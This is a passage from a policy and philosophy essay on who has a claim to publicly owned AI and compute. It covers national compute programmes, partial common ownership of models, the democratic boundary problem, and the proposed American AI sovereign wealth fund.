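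*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the programme reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. The National Science Foundation has now awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it. That money pays for organisation and support, not chips. By comparison, the Carnegie Endowment expects America's largest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, or $35 million every 27 minutes. The public doesn't own the resources that companies donate to the programme, and the companies could presumably stop donating them.

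California has a more ambitious plan. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) provides for CalCompute, a fully publicly owned cloud platform, preferably within the University of California. A 14-member consortium of academics, technical experts, union representatives and public-interest advocates would recommend who may use it and report by 1 January 2027. The provision takes effect only once the state funds it, and the state left it out of the budget in May 2026. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports that an independent group then organised its own consortium, with the responsible agency's approval.

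The group, a non-profit organisation also called CalCompute, asked donors for $10,000 to rent computing power. It argues that companies' hardware processes data that the public owns, so the public should have a say in how companies use that hardware. That argument could justify rules for handling Californians' medical records, but it concerns data and gives nobody a right to the chips. In November the agency recommended a publicly owned facility where independent researchers could test AI systems, funded by a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to outside verifiers. The state has also negotiated a half-price subscription to Anthropic's Claude for its agencies.

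The European Union has spent much more. EuroHPC, its shared supercomputing programme, has a budget of about 7 billion euros for 2021 to 2027. Researchers from universities, public bodies and industry can apply to use its machines for free, but companies must publish their results. One German machine, Jupiter, has 24,000 chips. The EU also planned to open 15 "AI Factories" by 2026, combining supercomputers with help for local firms. These would triple EuroHPC's AI capacity and focus more on start-ups and industry. Nagar and Eaves say this focus raises the question of whether public compute should go only to those who produce public goods.

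India's government mostly helps people rent computing power, by paying part of the price when researchers, students and entrepreneurs use chips that belong to commercial providers. By late 2025 it had reported a pool of about 38,000 chips at an average price of about 65 rupees an hour. A levy on India's digital economy might pay each resident 203 rupees a year, which would buy about three hours at that price. Vouchers of this kind leave the public owning nothing, and Davies and Vipra warn that they can end up subsidising established companies.

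None of these programmes lets citizens claim computing time just by asking. Dividing a small pool equally would be useless, even if it may sound more democratic. If the United States divided 5,000 chips among 340 million people, each person would get about eight minutes of one chip's time a year. It makes more sense to give the time to someone who can do something valuable with it and let everyone use the result. EuroHPC's publication rule works this way, because everyone can use the published findings even though each project's running time leaves less for others.

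### Who should use Europe's quantum computer

The European project OpenSuperQPlus faces the same choice about an even scarcer machine, the quantum computer it is building. Quantum computers use quantum physics to do some calculations that would be impractical on an ordinary computer. For *Exploring fair access to quantum computing*, Lane and Vermaas (2025) asked the project's researchers who should get to use the computer.

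Over 95 per cent of respondents said that promoting public goods within the EU was important or extremely important in deciding who should get access to the computer. More than half thought that advancing the EU's interests abroad or reducing global inequality had little relevance. Half thought it important that companies in the EU could make money from the computer, and half thought it completely irrelevant whether companies elsewhere could. They said the computer should primarily benefit EU taxpayers because EU taxpayers had funded it.

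But only 8 per cent thought that the public had a legitimate claim to use it. The respondents therefore treated taxpayer funding as a reason to put Europeans ahead of foreigners, but not as a reason to give taxpayers access. These positions are compatible, since a taxpayer can benefit from a new drug without programming a quantum computer. They show that paying for a machine may support a claim to its benefits but not a claim to use it.

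Lane and Vermaas object that the respondents assumed a zero-sum game, in which Europe loses whatever others gain. An hour on the machine is zero-sum, since a laboratory in Brazil can use it only if a laboratory in Europe doesn't. But Europeans can also benefit from a Brazilian discovery, perhaps more than from whatever they would have done with the hour.

The survey is weak evidence of what Europeans think. Lane and Vermaas don't say how many people answered. All the respondents were helping to build the computer, so it's no surprise that over 60 per cent gave top priority to research on quantum computing or quantum physics.

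### Twenty-one hours a year

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested in a podcast interview in May 2024 that people might one day receive a "universal basic compute" instead of a basic income. Everyone would get a share of a future model's computing power, and could use it, sell it or donate it to something like cancer research.

If Google's five million H100 equivalents are a quarter of the world's compute, the total today is about 20 million, or one chip for every 410 people. Dividing all of it equally would give each person about 21 hours of chip time a year, worth about $43 at a rent of $2 an hour, and leave nothing for anyone else. But compute is growing quickly, and OpenAI's own supply roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Altman was imagining a future in which far more compute does much of the world's work.

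Since people could sell their hours, the proposal would mostly be a basic income whose value depended on the price of compute. A farmer who had no use for compute would sell his hours to a company that did. He would do well if compute became scarce and badly if it became cheap, and a cash payment would spare him that risk. He would be safer receiving hours every year than a permanent share, because after selling one year's hours he would still get the next year's. RadicalxChange recounts that when Russia gave its citizens shares in state companies in the 1990s, well-connected buyers took them over cheaply within weeks.

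Altman also didn't explain why people have a right to the compute they would receive. If OpenAI made the offer itself, it would have to rent computing hours from cloud companies and give them away. That would be generous, but it wouldn't show that the compute had ever belonged to everyone.

### Nationalising the AI companies

Schneier and Sanders propose that the United States take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors lose faith in them. Both companies filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026. Schneier and Sanders doubt that the companies will make lasting profits, because their models are expensive to train and lose most of their value within months. But because many people find the products useful, Schneier and Sanders want the government to step in before the companies disappear.

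They would split each company in two. The researchers would work in something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress, and the computing operations would become utilities with local or regional owners. The models would be open, carry no advertising and be trained only on properly licensed data.

If a company fails and the government buys what is left, the public owns those assets because it paid for them, as it would own a bankrupt shipyard it had bought. This argument doesn't depend on who wrote the training data or who deserves the profits, and it doesn't support seizing a company that is doing well. People who want a public stake in a successful company usually propose that a national fund hold some of its shares.

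Even a failed company might be a disappointing purchase. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, so the government would get model weights, leases and employment contracts. To set up the utilities, it would also have to buy data centres, probably from Microsoft, Amazon or Google. The weights would soon be out of date, so most of the value would lie in the researchers, whom Schneier and Sanders want to put on civil-service pay. Some would leave if private laboratories could still pay more.

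It would also be expensive. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Schneier and Sanders put all the research and development that Congress funds at $200 billion, only four times as much. They reply that a public laboratory wouldn't have to keep up with its rivals and could train fewer and smaller models. That would be much less expensive, but the public would own a different and probably weaker product than the one they wanted to save.

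### A price at which anyone may buy

RadicalxChange discusses a design called partial common ownership, in which a private company may keep its model only if it names a price for it and regularly pays a percentage of that price into a public fund. Anyone who offers the named price may take the model. Naming a lower price reduces the company's fee but increases the risk that it will lose the model cheaply.

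Suppose a model is worth 60 to its owner, in millions of dollars. One potential taker comes along, whose own value for the model could be anything from 0 to 100 with equal probability. The owner doesn't know that value, names a price p, and pays a fee of f times p whether or not the model changes hands. The taker buys if the model is worth at least p to him, which has a probability of (100 − p)/100. The owner then receives p, and otherwise keeps a model worth 60. On average, the owner ends up with

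p × (100 − p)/100 + 60 × p/100 − f × p.

This is highest when p = 80 − 50f.

| Fee | Best price | Chance of a sale | Owner pays | Owner's average result | Average value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20% | 0 | 64 | 2 |
| 20% | 70 | 30% | 14 | 49 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 60 | 40% | 24 | 36 | 0 |
| 60% | 50 | 50% | 30 | 25 | 0.5 |

Without a fee, the owner asks 80 million for a model that is worth 60 million to them. A taker who values it at 70 million would get more out of it than the owner but won't pay 80 million, so society loses the value of that transfer. A 40 per cent fee makes the owner name the true value. Raising the price from 60 million to 61 million would give the owner about a 40 per cent chance of earning the extra million, but it would certainly add 0.4 million to the fee, so the owner would expect no gain. A 20 per cent fee removes three quarters of the lost value, even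 though the owner still overstates what the model is worth.

A fee can also be too high. At 60 per cent, the owner names a price of 50 and may lose the model to someone who values it at only 55. The right fee also depends on how much the owner values the model. If the owner valued it at 80, a 40 per cent fee would lead them to name a price of 70, and someone who valued it at 75 could take it. The government would have to set the fee without knowing any of these values.

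The fee also discourages companies from making models. Suppose this one cost 50 to train. Without a fee, the company can expect to earn 64 and will train it, but a 20 per cent fee would reduce that to 49, less than the cost of training. The public fund could use its income to subsidise training, but someone would then have to decide which models deserved a subsidy.

Taiwan used a system like this for land from 1954 to 1977, with the state as the only buyer that could force a sale. RadicalxChange argues that one buyer is enough to keep owners honest about prices if it has the money and clear rules. A model is much harder to take over than land because a company that hands over its weights can secretly keep a copy. The new owner would also need chips to run the model, so only a government or company with a lot of compute could credibly threaten to take it.

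### The highest bidder

AI also differs from land in a more basic way. The person who will pay most for a field can usually grow the most food on it, which is what society wants from fields. RadicalxChange concedes that this link is much weaker for AI, where the highest bidder is whoever can make the most money from the model. Suppose one company would use a model to help doctors read scans and values it at 60, while another would use it to keep lonely people talking to a chatbot for as long as possible and values it at 90. Partial common ownership gives the model to the second company, and the fee that discourages owners from overstating their price also makes this transfer more likely.

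RadicalxChange replies that a public trust could keep the model permanently and license only the right to run it. Democratic institutions would decide which uses were acceptable, regulators would approve operators, and the approved operators would bid for the licence. This would exclude the chatbot company if the rules forbade its planned use. But the rules can exclude only what somebody has thought to forbid and can detect. Two approved operators may differ in how carefully they test the model before each release. Careful testing costs money, so the more careful operator cannot afford to bid as much, and the licence will tend to go to the other one.

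## Rules for deciding who belongs to the group

Anyone who sets up a public trust to own a model has to decide which public it is for. It might be the people whose writing the model learned from, the taxpayers who financed the data centre, the workers whom the model replaces, or everyone alive. Sandel asked which community owns a person's talents, and the same question about AI has more possible answers.

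### Six rules

Nearly every proposal picks out its claimant group by one of six rules.

| Rule | Who belongs | Someone outside the group |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | People whose work or data went into the asset | A driver who loses his job to AI but never wrote anything online |
| Payment | Taxpayers or investors who financed the asset | A foreign novelist whose books trained the model |
| Effect | People whose lives the asset changes | A contributor whose life goes on as before |
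| Law | People who live under the same government | A foreigner who uses the model every day |
| Joining | People who sign up and whom the group accepts | Anyone who never heard of the group |
| Humanity | Every human being | No living person |

Different people qualify under different rules, so an argument for paying those who qualify under one rule doesn't justify paying those who qualify only under another. A translator in Lima whose published work is in a model's training data, and who has lost half her clients to the model, belongs to the group under the rules of contribution and effect. But she has no claim as an American taxpayer or resident, because she has never lived or paid tax in the United States. A retired postman in Ohio who stays off the internet does have that claim, because his taxes helped to pay for the research and he lives under the laws that govern the company. But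 he supplied no data and may hardly notice the model.

Two of the rules need further support to justify a claim. Joining a data union doesn't give anyone a right to be paid, although it may help members press a right they already have. Being human is a weak ground by itself, without a premise such as Paine's that the asset came from something everyone owned.

### How companies made AI and what it will do

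Furendal divides the four arguments for collective ownership into two kinds. The digital commons argument is backward-looking because it depends on how companies made AI. The other three are forward-looking because they depend on AI's effects, so they would be just as strong if a company had written all of its training data itself.

One argument concerns the welfare state, which depends heavily on taxing wages. If a machine, which pays no income tax, replaces a worker who paid $10,000 a year in income tax and now draws $15,000 in benefits, the treasury is $25,000 a year worse off. Furendal accepts that higher taxes on capital could fill the gap, but thinks public shareholdings could too. This argument applies to the people who rely on a particular treasury. It gives Danes a good reason to want shares in AI companies, which Denmark could buy, but it doesn't give them a right to shares in an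 American one.

Another argument is that the public should control AI democratically. Voters can influence AI through laws, but nobody elected the people who decide which models to build. Furendal suggests state-run AI companies, or seats on company boards for organisations that represent citizens. The natural group under this argument is everyone affected by the decisions, whether or not they depend on a welfare state.

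The last argument is about protecting democracy from the companies' owners. Rich companies lobby, but they can also influence politicians without asking for anything, because a region that needs jobs will offer tax breaks to attract them. A basic income would leave this power in place, and companies might use it to weaken any regulation. Furendal therefore considers this the most compelling case for changing who owns AI. I think it is a better case for reducing the companies' power than for public ownership, because breaking up a company would also reduce its power, without giving anyone shares. A government that owned half of an AI company would also have a financial reason to regulate it gently.

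People often use one argument to justify a collective right and a different one to decide who holds it. Furendal recommends a political story that begins with the digital commons and then describes workers displaced by automation as rightful owners. But if everyone inherited the commons, a banker who keeps her job owns as much of it as a driver who loses his. Losing his job didn't make the driver an owner, but he may need the money more, which is a reason to help him first.

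Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Right to AI* that everyone affected by AI should have a right to help govern it, and that people produce data together and should own it together. The people affected by a model may not be the people who produced its data. A family whose benefits depend on a model trained abroad may have produced none of its data, while the members of a chess forum may have produced some and be unaffected by the model.

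Remedies can also fail to reach members of the group. Furendal points out that turning AI companies into workers' cooperatives would do nothing for people elsewhere who lose their jobs to AI, and that nationalising American companies would leave most of the world without influence.

### A vote on who may vote

If the grounds point to different groups, a vote can't by itself settle which group should have the right, because someone must first decide who can vote. Suppose the owners of a Spanish-language model offer a tenth of its profits either to the citizens of Spain or to all native speakers of Spanish. If only Spain's nearly 50 million people vote, they will probably choose themselves. If all 500 million or so native speakers vote, those outside Spain can easily outvote those in Spain. Holding an earlier vote to choose between the two electorates would raise the same problem, as would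 any vote before that.

The political theorist Frederick Whelan described this regress in 1983 and called it the boundary problem. Democracy is a way for a group to make decisions, so he concluded that it "cannot be brought to bear on the logically prior matter" of who is in the group. Fung and Gray note that many theories of democracy avoid the issue by assuming a fixed set of citizens in a fixed territory.

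Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* illustrates the problem of deciding who should vote with Northern Ireland, an example that Whelan also used. Voters in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland approved the Good Friday Agreement of 1998 in referendums, while the UK government represented the people of Great Britain. Sincere democrats could have disagreed about who should vote. A traditional Unionist might have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or of Northern Ireland alone, but an Irish nationalist would have regarded either boundary as rigged.

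The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought every people should be left to define itself. Dahl objected that Britain would then count as a democracy at the end of the eighteenth century, when only one adult in twenty could vote. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, adds that on Schumpeter's view, campaigning for women's suffrage in the name of democracy would have been a mistake.

We can escape the regress if democracy is more than a procedure. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, argues that we can ask which values make voting worthwhile, such as political equality, and use them as a guide to who should vote. We can do the same for claims to AI. If the translator's claim rests on her contribution, then the group is everyone who contributed, and we don't need a vote to establish that. But people also disagree about the grounds for claims, and they can't settle that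 disagreement by vote without first deciding who votes.

### Everyone a decision might affect

The most popular rule among democratic theorists is the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. For example, Sweden built its Barsebäck nuclear plant just across the water from Copenhagen. Arrhenius points out that the Danes had hardly any democratic influence over where it was built, although they would arguably have suffered most from a serious accident. It is hard to believe that the decision was fully democratic just because Swedes had elected the parliament that made it.

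But the principle is difficult to state. Suppose a company will build a data centre in either Texas or Norway, and only the people its choice actually affects may vote on it. The voters should have been Texans if it chooses Texas and Norwegians if it chooses Norway, so we can't identify the voters until they have voted. Goodin regards this version as incoherent, but *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends a version limited to people who are actually affected.

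If both Texans and Norwegians may vote because each has something at stake in the choice, whoever writes the list of options also chooses the electorate. A company could exclude Kenyans by leaving a Kenyan site off the list, even if Kenyans badly wanted the jobs. Goodin therefore includes everyone who would probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". Since almost any government could do something that affects almost anyone, he concludes that ideally everyone in the world should vote on everything. He grants that this may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable while people care so little about distant strangers.

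Including people with no interest in the outcome is harmless only if they don't vote. Goodin thinks it is harmless even if they do, because they will vote at random. Suppose a town favours a new school by 12,000 votes to 8,000, and five billion unaffected adults each toss a coin to decide their vote. Their votes would favour neither side on average, but one side would typically get about 70,000 more of them than the other, so the town would get its school only about 52 per cent of the time.

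Some philosophers would instead give people influence in proportion to their stakes. Song replies that this could be even more radical. If an American trade decision threatened the livelihoods of many Latin Americans and only slightly raised prices for Americans, the Latin Americans should have the greater say. We would also have to decide which effects count. Arrhenius doesn't think his disgust at what you read gives him any say over it, however miserable it makes him. Presumably someone upset that strangers confide in chatbots has no claim to govern the chatbots either.

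The principle that everyone affected should have a say would give a very large number of people a say over AI. In *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Erman and Furendal (2025) start from the premise that AI affects everyone, and hold that who should have a say depends on why we value democracy. But if being affected is also a ground for payment, it is a poor basis for an equal dividend, because the payment should depend on how AI affects each person. A translator who loses $20,000 a year should get much more than a shopkeeper who loses nothing, and a patient whom AI cures of cancer should perhaps get nothing.

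### Everyone the law binds

The main alternative is the all-subjected principle, under which the people who have to obey a law should have a say in making it. This seems to explain why Danes don't vote in Swedish elections, and it looks much less demanding. But Arrhenius asks whether someone who spends a fortnight in South Africa every year, and has to obey its law while she is there, gets a small share of a vote. If being bound by a law means you could be prosecuted for breaking it, South African law also binds people who have never visited, because they could be prosecuted if they went there and broke it.

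Abizadeh argues that a state's border controls coerce foreigners too, since they threaten force against anyone who tries to enter without permission. On that view, if everyone subject to a law should have a say in it, most of humanity should have a say in American immigration policy. *Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius, 2024) concludes that even the best version of this "all-subjected" principle has serious difficulties, and that we might do better to treat being subject to a law as one way of being affected by it.

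The all-subjected principle may still be more useful for a government that uses AI. If a welfare office uses a model to decide who receives benefits, the decisions bind the applicants, who have a strong claim to help set the rules. A company that releases a new model may change millions of lives, but it doesn't command anyone. The principle therefore gives clearer support for a vote in the state that regulates the company than for a vote in the company itself.

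*Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?* (Rodin, 2025) argues that a democratic state has to be legitimate only in relation to its own citizens. That may be enough to justify a government to the people it governs, but it doesn't help when two groups claim the same money. Even if every Spaniard accepted a decision to keep the Spanish model's profits in Spain, a Mexican whose writing had trained the model could still object.

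### Dividing $350 billion

Arithmetic shows how much depends on the choice of group. The sponsor of a bill in the US Senate expects its fund to hold about $7 trillion of AI shares and pay out 5 per cent a year, as Fortune (2026) reports. That comes to $350 billion a year. These are the equal shares for four possible groups, with rounded populations:

| Group | Size | Yearly share |
|---|---|---|
| All human beings | 8.3 billion people | $42 |
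| Americans | 340 million people | $1,030 |
| American adults | 270 million people | $1,300 |
| Books on a list about as long as the Anthropic settlement's | 500,000 works | $700,000 a work |

Columbia Gorge News gives $1,045 for each American because it uses a slightly smaller population. Doubling the fund's value would double every share, but paying only Americans instead of everyone in the world multiplies the share by 24. Who belongs to the group can therefore matter more to an American than a large error in valuing the companies.

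Dividing the money this way doesn't show which group is entitled to it, and the largest share in the table is the most misleading. The Anthropic settlement made a one-time payment of about $3,000 per book. Each book would get $700,000 a year here only because we divided a huge sum among few books. Contribution wouldn't justify giving all the money to these books, since much else went into the models. A small share doesn't show that a claim is weak, either. For someone who lives on $3 a day, $42 is two weeks' income.

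A modest concession to a small group can be worth a lot to its members. If the listed books received a tenth of the payout, each would earn $70,000 a year, and each American would lose about $103. Authors would have a strong incentive to fight over which books are listed, and few other people would notice the cost.

In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2025) models when AI could fund public payments worth 11 per cent of American GDP, but states that the result doesn't identify who should receive the money. Automated tasks would have to become 5.6 times as productive as they were before AI if the government captured about 15 per cent of the income from AI, or 3.2 times as productive if it captured a third. Although the payments are measured against American GDP, nothing in the model requires the recipients to live in the United States.

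### Births, deaths and moves

The members of a fixed group can change. American citizens are a fixed group because their citizenship doesn't depend on any claim to AI, but people join and leave every day through birth, death and naturalisation. The copyright owners in the Anthropic settlement are a chosen group because they qualify through a closed list of books drawn up for the case.

A fund for a defined population has to choose between a closed list of members and a rolling one. If the $7 trillion fund gave all its shares to the Americans alive on one day, each would get about $20,600, and a baby born the next day would get nothing. If it paid out only the yearly $350 billion, the baby could receive about $1,030 in its first year. But adding a million members to a rolling list would reduce everyone's yearly payment by about $3.

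Existing members of a chosen group may want to close it to newcomers. Middle-class men who gained the vote in Britain in 1832 were not eager to extend it to workers, according to a chapter of *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (Bowman, 2022). A data union might likewise welcome new members before it signs a contract with a company, because each one slightly strengthens its threat to withhold data. It might turn them away once the company has agreed to pay a fixed sum, because each one would reduce the existing members' shares.

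Whether people still belong to the group after they migrate depends on the rule. If the translator moves from Lima to Madrid, she remains the author of her translations but now lives under Spanish law. Goodin suggests that a country should give the vote to people who intend to stay, which would explain why tourists don't have it. The political theorist Ashwini Vasanthakumar would also give exiles some say at home if they have a stake in how their country fares. Alaska pays its residents a yearly oil-fund dividend, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders puts at $1,000 for 2025. The state originally planned to pay residents more for each year they had lived there since 1959, but the US Supreme Court struck the plan down in 1982.

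The dead are a problem mainly for claims based on contribution, because they wrote much of the training data. A recent author's heirs may still own the copyright, but nobody owns the copyright in *Don Quixote*. Tracing descendants wouldn't help much, because a family claim soon becomes a claim by a large and vague population. Goodin imagines that everyone has two children and that a generation lasts 30 years. After 300 years, a person would have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation (he gives 256, which is the number after eight), and each of them would have 1,023 other ancestors equally far back. Cervantes's cultural heirs could be all Spaniards, everyone who reads Spanish or the whole human race, and we can't determine which from the fact that he wrote the book.

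Children can belong to the group before they can act for themselves. Parents could collect their dividends, or a fund could save the money until they grow up, much as Paine proposed paying a grant at 21. Goodin thinks parents are also reasonable guardians of their children's political interests, but doubts that anyone will care enough about particular descendants three centuries away. He would protect distant generations through legal duties instead, perhaps with a public commissioner to complain when a government neglects them. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, denies that we can affect people who live several generations from now, so the all-affected principle wouldn't require us to include them. A claim based on common inheritance doesn't depend on that dispute. If we are entitled to a share because earlier generations left their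 culture to everyone, it is hard to see why the people alive today may spend the whole fund. Paying out only its real returns would leave something for later generations.

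## The nation as claimant

Nearly every detailed plan for public ownership of AI names a nation as the owner. The most ambitious is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. The bill's premise is that all of humanity contributed to AI, but its payments would go to Americans, who are about 4 per cent of the world's population.

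### Half of every large AI company

The bill would tax companies in shares instead of money. It covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, chips and other AI hardware, large AI models or advanced robotics. Each company would have to issue the government as many new shares as already exist, which would give the government half the company. Since the company would get nothing in return, each old share would be worth about half as much. A company with other businesses would first have to separate them from its AI business, so the government would own half of Amazon's AI data centres but none of its grocery shops.

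Existing shareholders would bear the cost, and not all of them are rich. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders cites the company shares that state pension funds already own as a precedent for his fund. Those pension funds would lose about half the value of their AI holdings.

Sanders's summary of the bill, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, calls this a one-time tax, but the bill would tax later share issues too. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion after paying the tax, with the government and private shareholders each owning half. It then raises $40 billion by selling new shares, which makes it worth $240 billion. The government must still own half, or $120 billion, and the new investors own $40 billion. That leaves the original private shareholders with $80 billion, which is $20 billion less than before. They would have a strong reason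 to want the company to borrow the money instead. Giving shares to employees would trigger the same tax.

Seven commissioners would vote the government's shares and choose its representatives on each company's board. The bill gives them five goals (worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency), doesn't require them to seek the highest return, and protects board members who pursue these goals at the company's expense. With half the votes, the commissioners could block any decision that needs a majority, but couldn't pass one if all the other shareholders opposed it. The government would get half of every class of shares, so a founder who controls 60 per cent of the votes through special shares would keep only 30 per cent.

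### "The American people"

The summary estimates that the $7 trillion fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year, but the bill doesn't guarantee these payments. It authorises Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year on direct payments to "the American people" and on a decent standard of living for "every man, woman and child in the United States", so Congress could spend all of that money on hospitals and housing.

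Those two phrases describe slightly different groups. A Mexican citizen who works in Texas is in the United States but may not be one of "the American people", and an American who has retired to Portugal is one of them but lives abroad. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the recipients as taxpayers, which would leave out most children. Congress would have to decide who qualifies.

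The fund would also need enough cash to make the payments. Under the bill, no payout may require the fund to sell shares. If it sold none, it would need $350 billion a year in dividends, and the companies would have to pay their private shareholders the same amount, for a total of $700 billion a year. By comparison, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) estimates that major American technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic are still raising money, so large dividends are a long way off. The commissioners could sell 5 per cent of the fund's shares each year, but over ten years the government's stake would fall from 50 per cent to about 30, and the government could no longer block a decision on its own.

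According to the summary, AI companies rather than the government would bear the losses if the companies lost value. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the yearly payment would fall by half if the shares lost half their value.

In August, BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) listed one sponsor for the bill and no action since the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. The bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

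### Five per cent of OpenAI

In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would invest in AI companies and in other companies that use AI, and it could pay the returns directly to citizens. Gardels quotes the main passage in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The paper leaves open who would provide the initial money, and OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

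Sam Altman has separately suggested taxing companies above a certain size at 2.5 per cent of their market value each year, payable in shares. If the fund never sold its shares, it would own about 22 per cent of each company after ten years and half after about 27. The tax would eventually take as much as Sanders's, but companies would have decades to adjust.

OpenAI's reported offer to the government is much smaller, at 5 per cent of the company. The *Financial Times* reported the proposal in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Other leading American developers would also each give 5 per cent, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reports that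 the talks were at an early stage, that a deal might need an act of Congress, and that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would take part.

If each fund paid out 5 per cent of its value a year to 340 million Americans, the payments would be:

| Who gives what | Value of the fund | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| All companies under the Sanders bill give 50% | $7 trillion | $1,030 |
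| The same companies give 5% | $700 billion | $103 |
| OpenAI alone gives 5% | $42.6 billion | $6 |

President Trump has also said that he wants the public to have a share. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) reports that Trump announced in June that he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", and promised that the public would become "very rich". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI proposes handing over up to 5% stake to US government* quotes him saying the American public would essentially become "a partner" of the companies.

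His officials disagreed about how to do it. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured putting AI shares into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts that a 2025 law created for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Bessent's plan would direct the benefit to children, so a 55-year-old driver who lost his job to AI would get nothing from it unless he had a young child.

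The federal government has no wealth fund to hold the shares. In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan one, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that a president can't create one by executive order. According to the Congressional Research Service, the White House had released no details of its talks about AI stakes by July 2026.

### From humanity to Americans

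In the bill's findings, Sanders writes that AI gets its economic value from "humanity's collective intelligence", that a few oligarchs have essentially stolen the work of hundreds of millions of people, and that the wealth AI generates "must benefit humanity". But the rest of the bill provides only for Americans. His article likewise describes the public resource behind AI as the knowledge, creativity and labour "of mankind", then proposes payments to the American people. He doesn't explain why people in other countries should be excluded.

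Americans supplied part of that resource, probably much more than 4 per cent of it, since so much of the web is in English. If contribution is the basis for the claim and they supplied, say, 40 per cent, they are entitled to $140 billion of the $350 billion payout, or about $412 each, and the fund owes the other $210 billion to people abroad.

If China passed a law like the Sanders bill, taking half of every large Chinese AI company because humanity's knowledge had built their models, and then spent all the money on Chinese citizens, American novelists whose books had trained those models might reasonably object. Peruvian novelists could make the same objection to the Sanders bill.

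There are several ways to fill the gap, but some of them justify only a national tax, not a national property right. A government that taxes whisky needs to set a fair rate and spend the money well, but it doesn't have to show that it owned any of the whisky. Repealing the whisky tax takes nothing from anyone, whereas repealing the Sanders tax would give away the public's property if the American public already owned half of OpenAI.

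The simplest argument is that OpenAI is in the United States, so the United States may tax it. This explains why Congress can collect the money and Peru's parliament can't. Governments normally spend taxes on their own residents, so paying the money to Americans would also be unremarkable. But the same argument would justify a tax on casinos, and it doesn't depend on the findings about humanity. It supports a national tax without establishing a national property right.

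The difference could matter in court. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders may challenge the constitutionality of the transfer. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, so challengers would presumably argue that a demand for half of a company is a taking rather than a tax. Sanders could fully answer that argument if the public already owned the shares, but he hasn't established that it does.

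A national claim could also rest on American public research, though research grants seldom buy shares and taxpayers in other countries paid too. The World Wide Web, which carried most of the training data, began at CERN, a physics laboratory that European governments fund. If paying for early research gave a country a property right, Americans would have to share the fund with the Swiss and the French.

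A government can instead buy shares. The American government acquired part of Intel in 2025 in return for grants, and Britain launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to invest in British AI start-ups. The British public will own whatever that fund buys. The Sanders bill doesn't propose to pay for its $7 trillion of shares, which would be a very large purchase for a government that already runs a deficit.

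### Lost jobs and fellow citizens

The bill's supporters could also argue that Americans will bear the costs of AI. The Congressional Research Service found no evidence of widespread job losses from AI as of July 2026, but they may still come. If they do, Furendal's worry about the welfare state would apply to the US Treasury, and that would be a strong reason for a national tax on AI companies.

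Job loss from AI is a weaker reason for an equal dividend, because the losses would be very unequal. If AI displaced ten million workers, the fund's annual $350 billion could pay each of them $35,000 a year. The argument also applies to people abroad. A call-centre worker in Manila may lose her job to an American model, and her government has much less power to tax the company that made it.

A better version of the argument treats shares in AI companies as insurance. If AI replaces many workers, these companies will probably be worth a lot, so a fund that owned shares in them would pay most when people most needed the money. That risk gives Americans a reason to want the shares, but it doesn't entitle them to the shares, just as the risk of fire doesn't entitle homeowners to free insurance.

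Many people think we owe more to our fellow citizens than to foreigners, because we live under the same laws, pay into the same institutions and depend on one another. If so, Congress may spend its revenue on poor Americans before poorer Peruvians. But a duty to put some people first applies only to what we are free to give, just as a mother may spend her wages only on her own children but may not give them a neighbor's bicycle.

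If Sanders argues that the money belongs to humanity, it becomes much harder for him to justify giving Americans priority. If the money is ordinary tax revenue, special duties among citizens may justify spending it on Americans. But if it belongs to humanity, as the findings imply, part of it already belongs to the Peruvians, and Americans' duties to one another don't entitle them to keep that part.

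On the most sympathetic reading, the bill is a first step. No world government can tax OpenAI, but Congress can, so sharing the money with 340 million people is perhaps better than leaving it with a few thousand. OpenAI seems to take a similar view. Its paper is mostly about the United States, but The Decoder quotes it as saying that the solutions "must ultimately be global".

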